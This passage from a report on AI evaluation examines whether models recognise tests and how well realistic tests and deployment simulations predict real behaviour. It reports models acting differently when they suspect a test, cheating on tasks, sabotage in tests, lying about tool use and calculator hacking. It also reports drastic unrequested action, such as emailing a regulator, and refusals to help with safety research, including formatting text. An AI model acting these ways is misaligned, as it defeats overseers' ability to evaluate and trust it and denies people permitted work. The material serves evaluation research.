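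A model may never recognize that it is being tested, or it may recognize every test but never act differently. In the second case, its results are sound. Evidence about recognition is therefore little help in estimating the error in a score until someone also measures how recognition affects behaviour.

### How testers measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested is to look for unprompted mentions of the possibility. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used this method at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, then searched the models' reasoning and output for references to being tested. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 36.3% of cases and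 a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

Souly and colleagues observed that models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so a mention may not reflect a lasting belief. A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it, so a low count of mentions is weak evidence that the test was convincing.

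Another method is to ask the model after the task whether the conversation was a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not reveal whether the model had recognized the test during the task. A teacher asked after a lesson whether the stranger at the back was an inspector may realize only then that he probably was. The wording of the question also matters. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so they selected the best set for each.

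Testers can also measure how well a model can tell test transcripts from real ones. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses would score 0.5, and one that discriminates perfectly would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each company's range, the newest model scored highest.

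This method has its own bias. Li and colleagues found that all their judges, whichever company made them, tended to take transcripts written by Claude models for real use. Among real transcripts, the model that wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in ratings. An evaluator who mixes real transcripts from several companies' models may therefore partly be measuring how well the judge recognizes a rival model's style. Having the judge rewrite the last few messages did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own family of models.

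The distinction between maximum and typical performance also applies to recognizing a test. A model asked to spot the test shows its maximum performance, on a task it might never have taken up unprompted. Its spontaneous mentions of being tested are closer to typical performance, but they omit any recognition it doesn't express. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore treat mentions as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and success at telling transcripts apart as probably closer to an upper bound.

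Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on that activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7, though it might have been detecting some other difference between the prompts. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic method that turns internal activity into readable text. That method found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but under 1% of real conversations.

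### Fake surroundings and suspicious requests

A model may suspect a test because the surroundings look fake or because the request is unusual. Souly and colleagues call the first cause environment-driven and the second task-driven, and they devised a way to tell them apart.

Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. It often does this badly, for instance by inventing a suspiciously convenient tool. They built a harness that copies the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took records of their staff's work with the real Claude Code, summarized each task, and had the auditor simulate it in the new harness. Because the tasks were the same, a model could tell the simulation from the original only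 by its surroundings.

The models mostly failed to tell simulated transcripts from real ones. Shown one of each side by side, the best model, the early Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance.

The same harness did not disguise the most important tests, which gave the target an opportunity to sabotage safety research, such as research meant to make the target less inclined to preserve itself. Every model compared could tell these transcripts from real ones, often citing the high stakes and sensitivity of the request. More realistic tools would not have helped, just as a bank clerk offered a large bribe may suspect an internal investigation however well the investigator plays a customer.

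Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion does no harm if the same requests also occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. q₁ then equals q₂ in the formula above, and the differential is zero. But they think that models probably do not yet get many such high-stakes tasks in real use. Until they do, nobody can check whether suspicion is equally common in tests and in real use.

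The new harness also reduced spontaneous mentions of testing, so recognition fell on more than one measure. The study could not determine whether behaviour changed, because it found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm.

In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with simulated safety research, and the researchers met similar refusals twice in their real work. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 would not help format text that described the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that the refusals were not just a response to an artificial setting.

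### Making the tests more realistic

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues published two methods for making Petri's tests harder to recognize. The first, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it. In the main version, the auditor drafts four possible next moves. A copy of the target criticizes each draft for looking like a test, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses whichever version seems more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts go through a knockout, and the winner goes into the test.

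Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the result by showing the target a complete test transcript beside a real one and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the target chose the test transcript. It would be about 50% if the target could not tell the two apart.

| Target model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
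| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

All four models still picked the real transcript at least 74% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of testing also fell, though GPT-5.5 had made hardly any even under ordinary Petri, where it picked the real transcript 99% of the time. Its reasoning was only sometimes visible, which may partly explain why it mentioned testing so rarely, but an evaluator who relied on mentions alone would have thought the tests convincing.

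The second method, DISH, is for tests of coding agents. It runs the target inside a product's real harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, instead of an imitation, and intercepts the messages going in and out. DISH raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the other four models tested stayed at 3% or below. It did not reduce spontaneous mentions. Combining the two methods gave the highest win rate for every model, reaching 9% for GPT-5.5.

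Many of these tests involved dramatic requests, which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started tests from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Even with these ordinary tasks, neither method alone raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. At least on this measure, the tests of these newer models did not reach the near-parity that Souly and colleagues achieved with earlier ones.

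The last column of the table shows that behaviour changed as well, but critique refinement had also made the tests longer, more gradual and less blatant, which seems to explain much of the difference. Under ordinary Petri, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. These three conditions never occurred together in the more realistic tests, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it went along with harm hidden in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning.

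These are useful findings about what models do in more plausible situations. They do not show that lower suspicion changed the models' behavior, because the requests and the pressure on the models also differed. Separating these effects would require giving models the same request in more and less convincing surroundings.

Google's work on Gemini agents raises the same difficulty, and the change in behaviour was larger. David Lindner, Victoria Krakovna and Sebastian Farquhar tested the agents with Gram, a framework similar to Petri. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

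The Gram result suggests that artificial tests can exaggerate misconduct as well as conceal it. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect concealment, with a model hiding misconduct when it suspects a test and revealing it when the test is convincing. The agents may have played along with a scenario they did not take seriously. Or the nudges may have caused the sabotage, in which case removing them would have reduced it even in an unconvincing setting. Either way, a test with few nudges is the better guide to what an agent will do in ordinary use, where few people encourage it to commit sabotage. Developers may also want a test with many nudges to see how the agent responds to pressure.

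Testers can invent less by starting from real material. LURE, a method by Igor Ivanov and David Africa, replays a record of an agent's real work and adds the test request at the end, though a strange request can still arouse suspicion. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays real conversations without adding a test request, so it can only observe models in situations that users have already created.

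### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Experiments that directly alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested are more informative than comparisons of transcripts with and without suspicion. Such comparisons are not enough to show that suspicion affects behaviour, because blatant scenarios arouse more suspicion and may also be easier to handle well. Suspicion and good behaviour would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

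Vishwarupe and colleagues report that models' covert misbehaviour increased when OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research suppressed the models' written reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they added such reasoning. Training against scheming had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of its apparent benefit may have come from the models recognizing tests.

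Anthropic instead altered a model's internal activity. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card (the developer's published report on its testing), quotes the company's finding that inhibiting signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful instructions and misuse, but results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic suggested either that the model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in the tests, or that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognizes attempted misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

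Knecht and colleagues, however, found that adding or removing explicit statements about testing had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models, as cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. The same paper cites earlier research in which the effects differed between models in both size and direction, so no single correction could make test results predict how every model behaves outside tests.

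The latest system cards show that recognition of tests is rising. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported a high score for evaluation awareness in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigating model examines the target's internal activity, and a judge gives a high score only if recognition of a test appears connected to a specific choice the target made.

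That is stronger evidence than a mention, but cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model might refuse a harmful request partly because it suspects a test, even though it would have refused without that suspicion. The 43% also comes from audits, which are designed to provoke unusual behaviour, so it cannot be treated as a rate for tests in general.

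*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

One small experiment on Fable 5.2, the companion to Mythos 5.2, did measure the change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts with the original instructions, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

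Only that line changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of an announcement better than the Dutch study did. It covers only one task, though, and peralice calls the work tentative. The line may also have reminded the model to behave, because it mentions that behaviour is being measured. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate task from an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws and was not built as a trap.

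The effect matters for comparing models as well as for forecasting one model's behavior. The two versions' cheating rates differed by 23 percentage points without the announcement and by 46 with it, so a developer who announced the test to both versions would have seen an improvement twice as large.

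## Whether resemblance to real use improves prediction

A test that people could mistake for real work may still fail to predict how well they do that work. Employers have long checked their tests by calculating the correlation between people's scores and a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. Psychologists call this correlation the test's predictive validity.

### Work samples and other hiring tests

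The work sample is the hiring test that most resembles a job. All applicants perform selected tasks from the job under the same conditions and scoring rules. In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell argued that such tests should predict well because they sample the behaviour the employer cares about. An intelligence test gives only a sign of that behaviour, so the employer has to infer how the applicant would do the job.

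In *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, Smith (1991) reviews studies with conflicting results. In one from 1972, maintenance mechanics at a food company installed pulleys, repaired a gearbox and aligned a motor. Their scores correlated with their supervisors' ratings of all three qualities, whereas none of the paper-and-pencil tests gave a statistically significant result. In a 1971 study, sewing-machine operators did tasks almost identical to parts of shirt-making, including stitching a pattern on a production machine that ran slower than usual. Their scores' correlations with their piece-rate earnings were −.02, −.06 and −.08.

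Nobody established why the sewing tests failed. Earnings may have been a poor measure of performance, as Smith suggests. The gap between maximum and typical performance may also have contributed, because the tests timed a short burst of work, while piece-rate earnings depend on keeping up the pace all day.

In 1984 John and Ronda Hunter averaged hundreds of such results for two selection problems. For choosing among people who already know the job, work samples had an average correlation of .54 with performance, and tests of mental ability and coordination averaged .53. For hiring beginners who will be trained, a work sample is of little use because the applicants can't yet do the work. The nearest equivalent is a job tryout, which averaged .44, compared with .53 for the ability tests. The tryout is much more realistic than the ability tests, but a beginner's first attempts may reveal little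 about how they will do after training. The tryout average is also less certain because it comes from only 20 results, compared with 425 for the ability tests.

Later researchers lowered most of these estimates. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its own figures with a widely cited list from 1998.

| Test | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Likely range across settings (80%) |
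|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job-knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules. A job-knowledge test covers facts and procedures that the work requires.

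### The correction for range restriction

Researchers rarely have performance results for everyone who took a test, because employers hire only some test takers. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) give the example of the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. Admitted students have higher scores than applicants in general, and their scores usually vary less. This reduced variation, called range restriction, makes the correlation between scores and later results lower than it would be if the school had admitted everyone.

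The usual correction needs two numbers. Let r be the correlation among the people hired, and let u be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. The estimated correlation among all applicants is

R = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r is .30 and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much, R is .43.

Calculating u requires the applicants' scores. Studies that test applicants and follow up those who get the job have these scores, but studies that test current employees do not. For decades, researchers took the average u from studies of applicants and applied it to every study.

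Sackett and colleagues found that about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them, so their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do. If u is really 1.05 for these employees, the correction should raise an observed correlation of .30 only to .31. If eight studies tested employees and two tested applicants, and all ten observed .30, the blanket correction gives .43, but correcting each type separately gives an average of .34. SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, summarizes Sackett and colleagues' rule as "when in doubt, don't correct", meaning that researchers who have no sound estimate of u should leave the correlation alone.

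Critics have replied that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but calculate that it would matter only if the employer had hired no more than about 10% of applicants, using a method that correlated above .70 with the test. They find it implausible that most of the studies met these conditions.

The estimate for general ability fell from .51 to .31 because the correction changed. In a later analysis of 113 studies from this century, it was .23. That paper suggests the estimate is lower because fewer jobs are now in manufacturing and more depend on teamwork, which ability tests predict less well.

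The estimate for work samples fell for other reasons. In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth and colleagues (2005) found an average observed correlation of .26, or .33 after correcting for the unreliability of performance measures. They did not correct for range restriction, and they report that Hunter and Hunter's older figure of .54 was not corrected for it either. They did exclude flawed data. An influential review from 1974 had counted some written knowledge tests as work samples. Some of its studies compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which inflates a correlation. In others, the person judging job performance knew the work-sample scores or had given the test, and six results with this flaw averaged .69. Hunter and Hunter left no record of the studies they used, so nobody can say how far these faults explain the .54.

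### How much closeness to the job adds

On the revised figures, work samples account for about 11% of the variation in job performance, while general ability accounts for about 10%, or 5% on the newer estimate. Building a test out of the job itself therefore improves prediction only modestly.

The two best tests in the table also look less like the job than a work sample does. An accountant might answer questions about accounting rules in one and describe to a panel how she once handled a difficult client in the other, neither of which is how she spends her working day. But both tests take their content from the particular job, as work samples do, and Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific tests generally predict better than measures of general traits. Covering what a job requires therefore seems to matter more than resembling it.

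The comparison is rough. Roth and colleagues found only one usable study that gave a work sample to applicants, so nearly all the evidence concerns people already in the job, whose experience could have raised both their test scores and their performance ratings. The ranking also depends on the corrections. Sackett and colleagues first assumed that performance ratings had a reliability of .60, but for managers it is closer to .46. Changing this assumption raised the estimate for assessment centres, in which candidates (mostly for management) work through simulated tasks, from .29 to .33 (.29 × √(.60/.46) = .33).

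A researcher can also make the test and the measure of success too much alike. In 1982, Ivan Robertson and Rajvinder Kandola reviewed studies that had compared one work sample with another, which was often longer. The median correlations were .49 for manual tasks and .75 for decision-making exercises. They cautioned that such figures are closer to reliability than to validity, because someone still has to infer how either test relates to the job. A developer who validates a new agent benchmark against an older one must likewise infer how either benchmark relates to real use.

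### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared forecasts with real use for its GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the model now in service. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
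2. The new model writes a reply in its place.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet defined.
4. For each kind that the researchers track, a grading model with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels replies from real use, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from which OpenAI had removed identifying information. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

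Forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the later forecasts.

Revising the forecasts did not always make them more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave an early estimate that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, but the rate in real use was 63.4.

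The table shows six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
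| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the first three very well and got the direction of change right for hateful content. For fabricated facts and calculator hacking, it predicted a fall, but both rates rose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. If the real rate were 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

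### What the forecasts had to beat

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts. Both methods had results for nine kinds of disallowed content across three successive releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller across all 27 cases, with the simulation correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

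The difficult prompts were a weak baseline because OpenAI had not built them to forecast rates. They come from real conversations in which earlier models had done badly, and OpenAI warns in the system card that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, but the grader found harassment in only 0.06% of its replies to real users. To forecast rates from the prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of content to the results of just three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4.

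Three of the six wrong directions were also ties. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts gave no direction, and the study counted this as a miss each time. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10.

The 1.5-times condition is also hard to apply before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change that much. A developer can only pick out the cases where the simulation forecasts a large change. The study's figures include 12 forecasts of at least a 1.5-times change, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of them. That is still a useful record, though two of the ten were borderline after rounding.

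A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than this baseline, and the results did not support it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It did better where rates changed substantially, with the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other nine.

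Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of .91 between forecast and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reproduces this pattern will have a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about .88 for the simulation and .87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

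The replays and the difficult prompts are both real conversations, but OpenAI chose the replays at random and the prompts because of past failures. The gap between 92% and 54% is therefore evidence for sampling conversations in proportion to how often they occur, but it is little evidence about whether a realistic test predicts better than an artificial one. The study's analysis of its own errors provides better evidence on that question.

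### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 again after release, this time on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and P the rate in real use. Then

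F/P = (F/S) × (S/P)

The first ratio reflects the change in users' conversations, because the model and the simulated surroundings are the same in both. The second reflects the surroundings, because the conversations come from the same period of use.

Differences between the test's surroundings and those of real use caused most of the largest errors. The largest error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. If the surroundings had matched perfectly, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. Realism clearly mattered here, but it was missing from the software, where a person reading the conversations would not have noticed.

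Calculator hacking is also the study's one example of discovering a new problem. A model that does it uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release from GPT-5 conversations, the audit found it. The new model produced the fault in its replies, so the old conversations did not need to contain it. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The case also shows that a simulation can reveal a fault and still, two releases later, give a very inaccurate estimate of how common it will be.

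Changes in users caused little error here, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same service, released three months apart. A model with new tools, or one that people trust with new kinds of work, could attract very different requests. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend using the most recent conversations. Their sample also left out business accounts, programmers who use the models through their own software, and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

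### Recognition in replayed conversations

Replayed conversations seem to arouse no more suspicion than real ones. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, including ordinary programming and mathematics benchmarks. The model mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests, depending on the type. All the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

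In the earlier formula, q₁ and q₂ are then nearly equal, so recognition adds little error to the forecast. But this comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations. In a true forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the change of style might help it recognize the test.

### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying is harder when the model also takes actions. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

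Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. When the simulator had little information, a third model comparing a real ending with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

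To check the rates, they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks and found roughly as much misbehaviour as in the real records. This supports the simulated tools, but this test is easier than forecasting a new model. The simulator can reuse many of the original responses when it simulates the same model, but fewer when a new model takes a different route through the task.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

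### Old public conversations

Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private records, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test shows how much accuracy drops when the conversations are real but out of date.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that predictions from replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, the uses that have changed most since 2023. In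 about two-thirds of the sampled conversations the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

For ranking models, close resemblance to current use seems to matter much less. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked a GPT-5.4 judge to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which uses invented and often dramatic scenarios. The two rankings had a correlation of .97 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring the general quality of a model's behaviour, in which case Petri's overall score reveals less about rare, serious misconduct than one would expect from its scenarios. A tester who only wants to know which model is better behaved may get much the same answer from old WildChat prompts as from Petri, though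 neither ranking gives the rate at which any of the models will misbehave.

### Graders and forecasts

All these comparisons use the same grader before and after release. This keeps the measurement constant, but it also hides any mistake the grader makes both times. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the outcome will both be half the true rate and will still agree. The hiring studies in which a supervisor already knew the test scores had a related fault, because their measure of success was not independent of the test either.

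A grader may also make more mistakes with one model than another. *GPT 5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's next release, notes that replayed conversations showed GPT-5.5 pretending to be human and giving overconfident answers more often. OpenAI thought false alarms might explain the results and planned to investigate. The commentary argues that a developer without time to check its grader should assume the worst, which seems right for a release decision. People could settle such doubts by reading a random sample of replies, including some the grader passed.

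### Failures too rare to appear

A random sample of ordinary use contains few examples of anything rare. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A sample with no failures is easy to misread, but a short calculation shows what it can establish.

Suppose each reply fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05:

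(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system with no failures in 100,000 replays could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million. At that rate, a service that sends ten million replies a day could produce 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one per million, the developer would need three million replays without a failure.

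The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 60 per million. Unknown kinds of failure are even harder to rule out, because an audit may need several examples to detect a pattern. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Even with about 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 29 per million.

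A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example of a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which serious failures are likely, then weighting the results to match real use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous chemicals, and a certain failure happens only in those conversations. If 100,000 replays of them contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 30 per million within that group and 0.03 per million across all use.

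The gain depends on knowing where the failure can occur. If it can also occur in the other 999 conversations, the developer must establish a separate limit for those, which again takes millions of replays. Weighting doesn't help either with a danger that arises only when people ask a new model for things they never asked of the old one. Testers looking for that danger have to write the requests themselves.

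## Real users and real standards of acceptable work

A replayed conversation contains a real person's words, but that person never reads the new model's reply. If the reply explains something badly, the replay can't show whether the person would have misunderstood, asked again or given up. It also can't show whether they would have accepted the work. Most benchmarks also leave out the people who use the system and the standard by which someone accepts its work.

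### How realistic existing benchmarks are

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers. Among other things, the experts recorded how closely each benchmark's tasks resembled real ones.

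| Type of task | Example | Share of benchmarks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real task | Writing a database query to answer a request in plain English | under 10% |
| Partly real | Shopping tasks collected from real people, done on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed | Questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe | 40.7% |

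Some benchmarks use several types, but 28.5% use constructed tasks alone. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert read 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also stops at 2024, so newer benchmarks may be more realistic.

Even when a benchmark uses a complete real task, it usually doesn't include a user. In the database example, the benchmark supplies a finished request. A real colleague might ask for the wrong figures, notice the mistake when the answer arrives, and ask again.

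Using material from real users does not make those users part of the test. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks used to judge how well models behave. One of these, WildBench, draws on more than a million real conversations. None of the 16 scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating what the model is unsure of.

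Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two clinics that use the same model. One passes the doctor's question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems respond quite differently to a question about a drug interaction, and no test of the model alone could reveal this. Testing a clinic's whole system would show how it responds, but the test would have to include doctors to show whether they answer the extra questions or skip them.

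### Novices in a laboratory

Trials with human users have sometimes produced results far below what benchmarks led experts to expect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in biology. By mid-2025, leading models outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and researchers worried that the models might help untrained people acquire skills that could be misused. The trial tested whether they did.

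The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. All of them first received four hours of training in using language models. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

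The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

That result is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as people without AI to being 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

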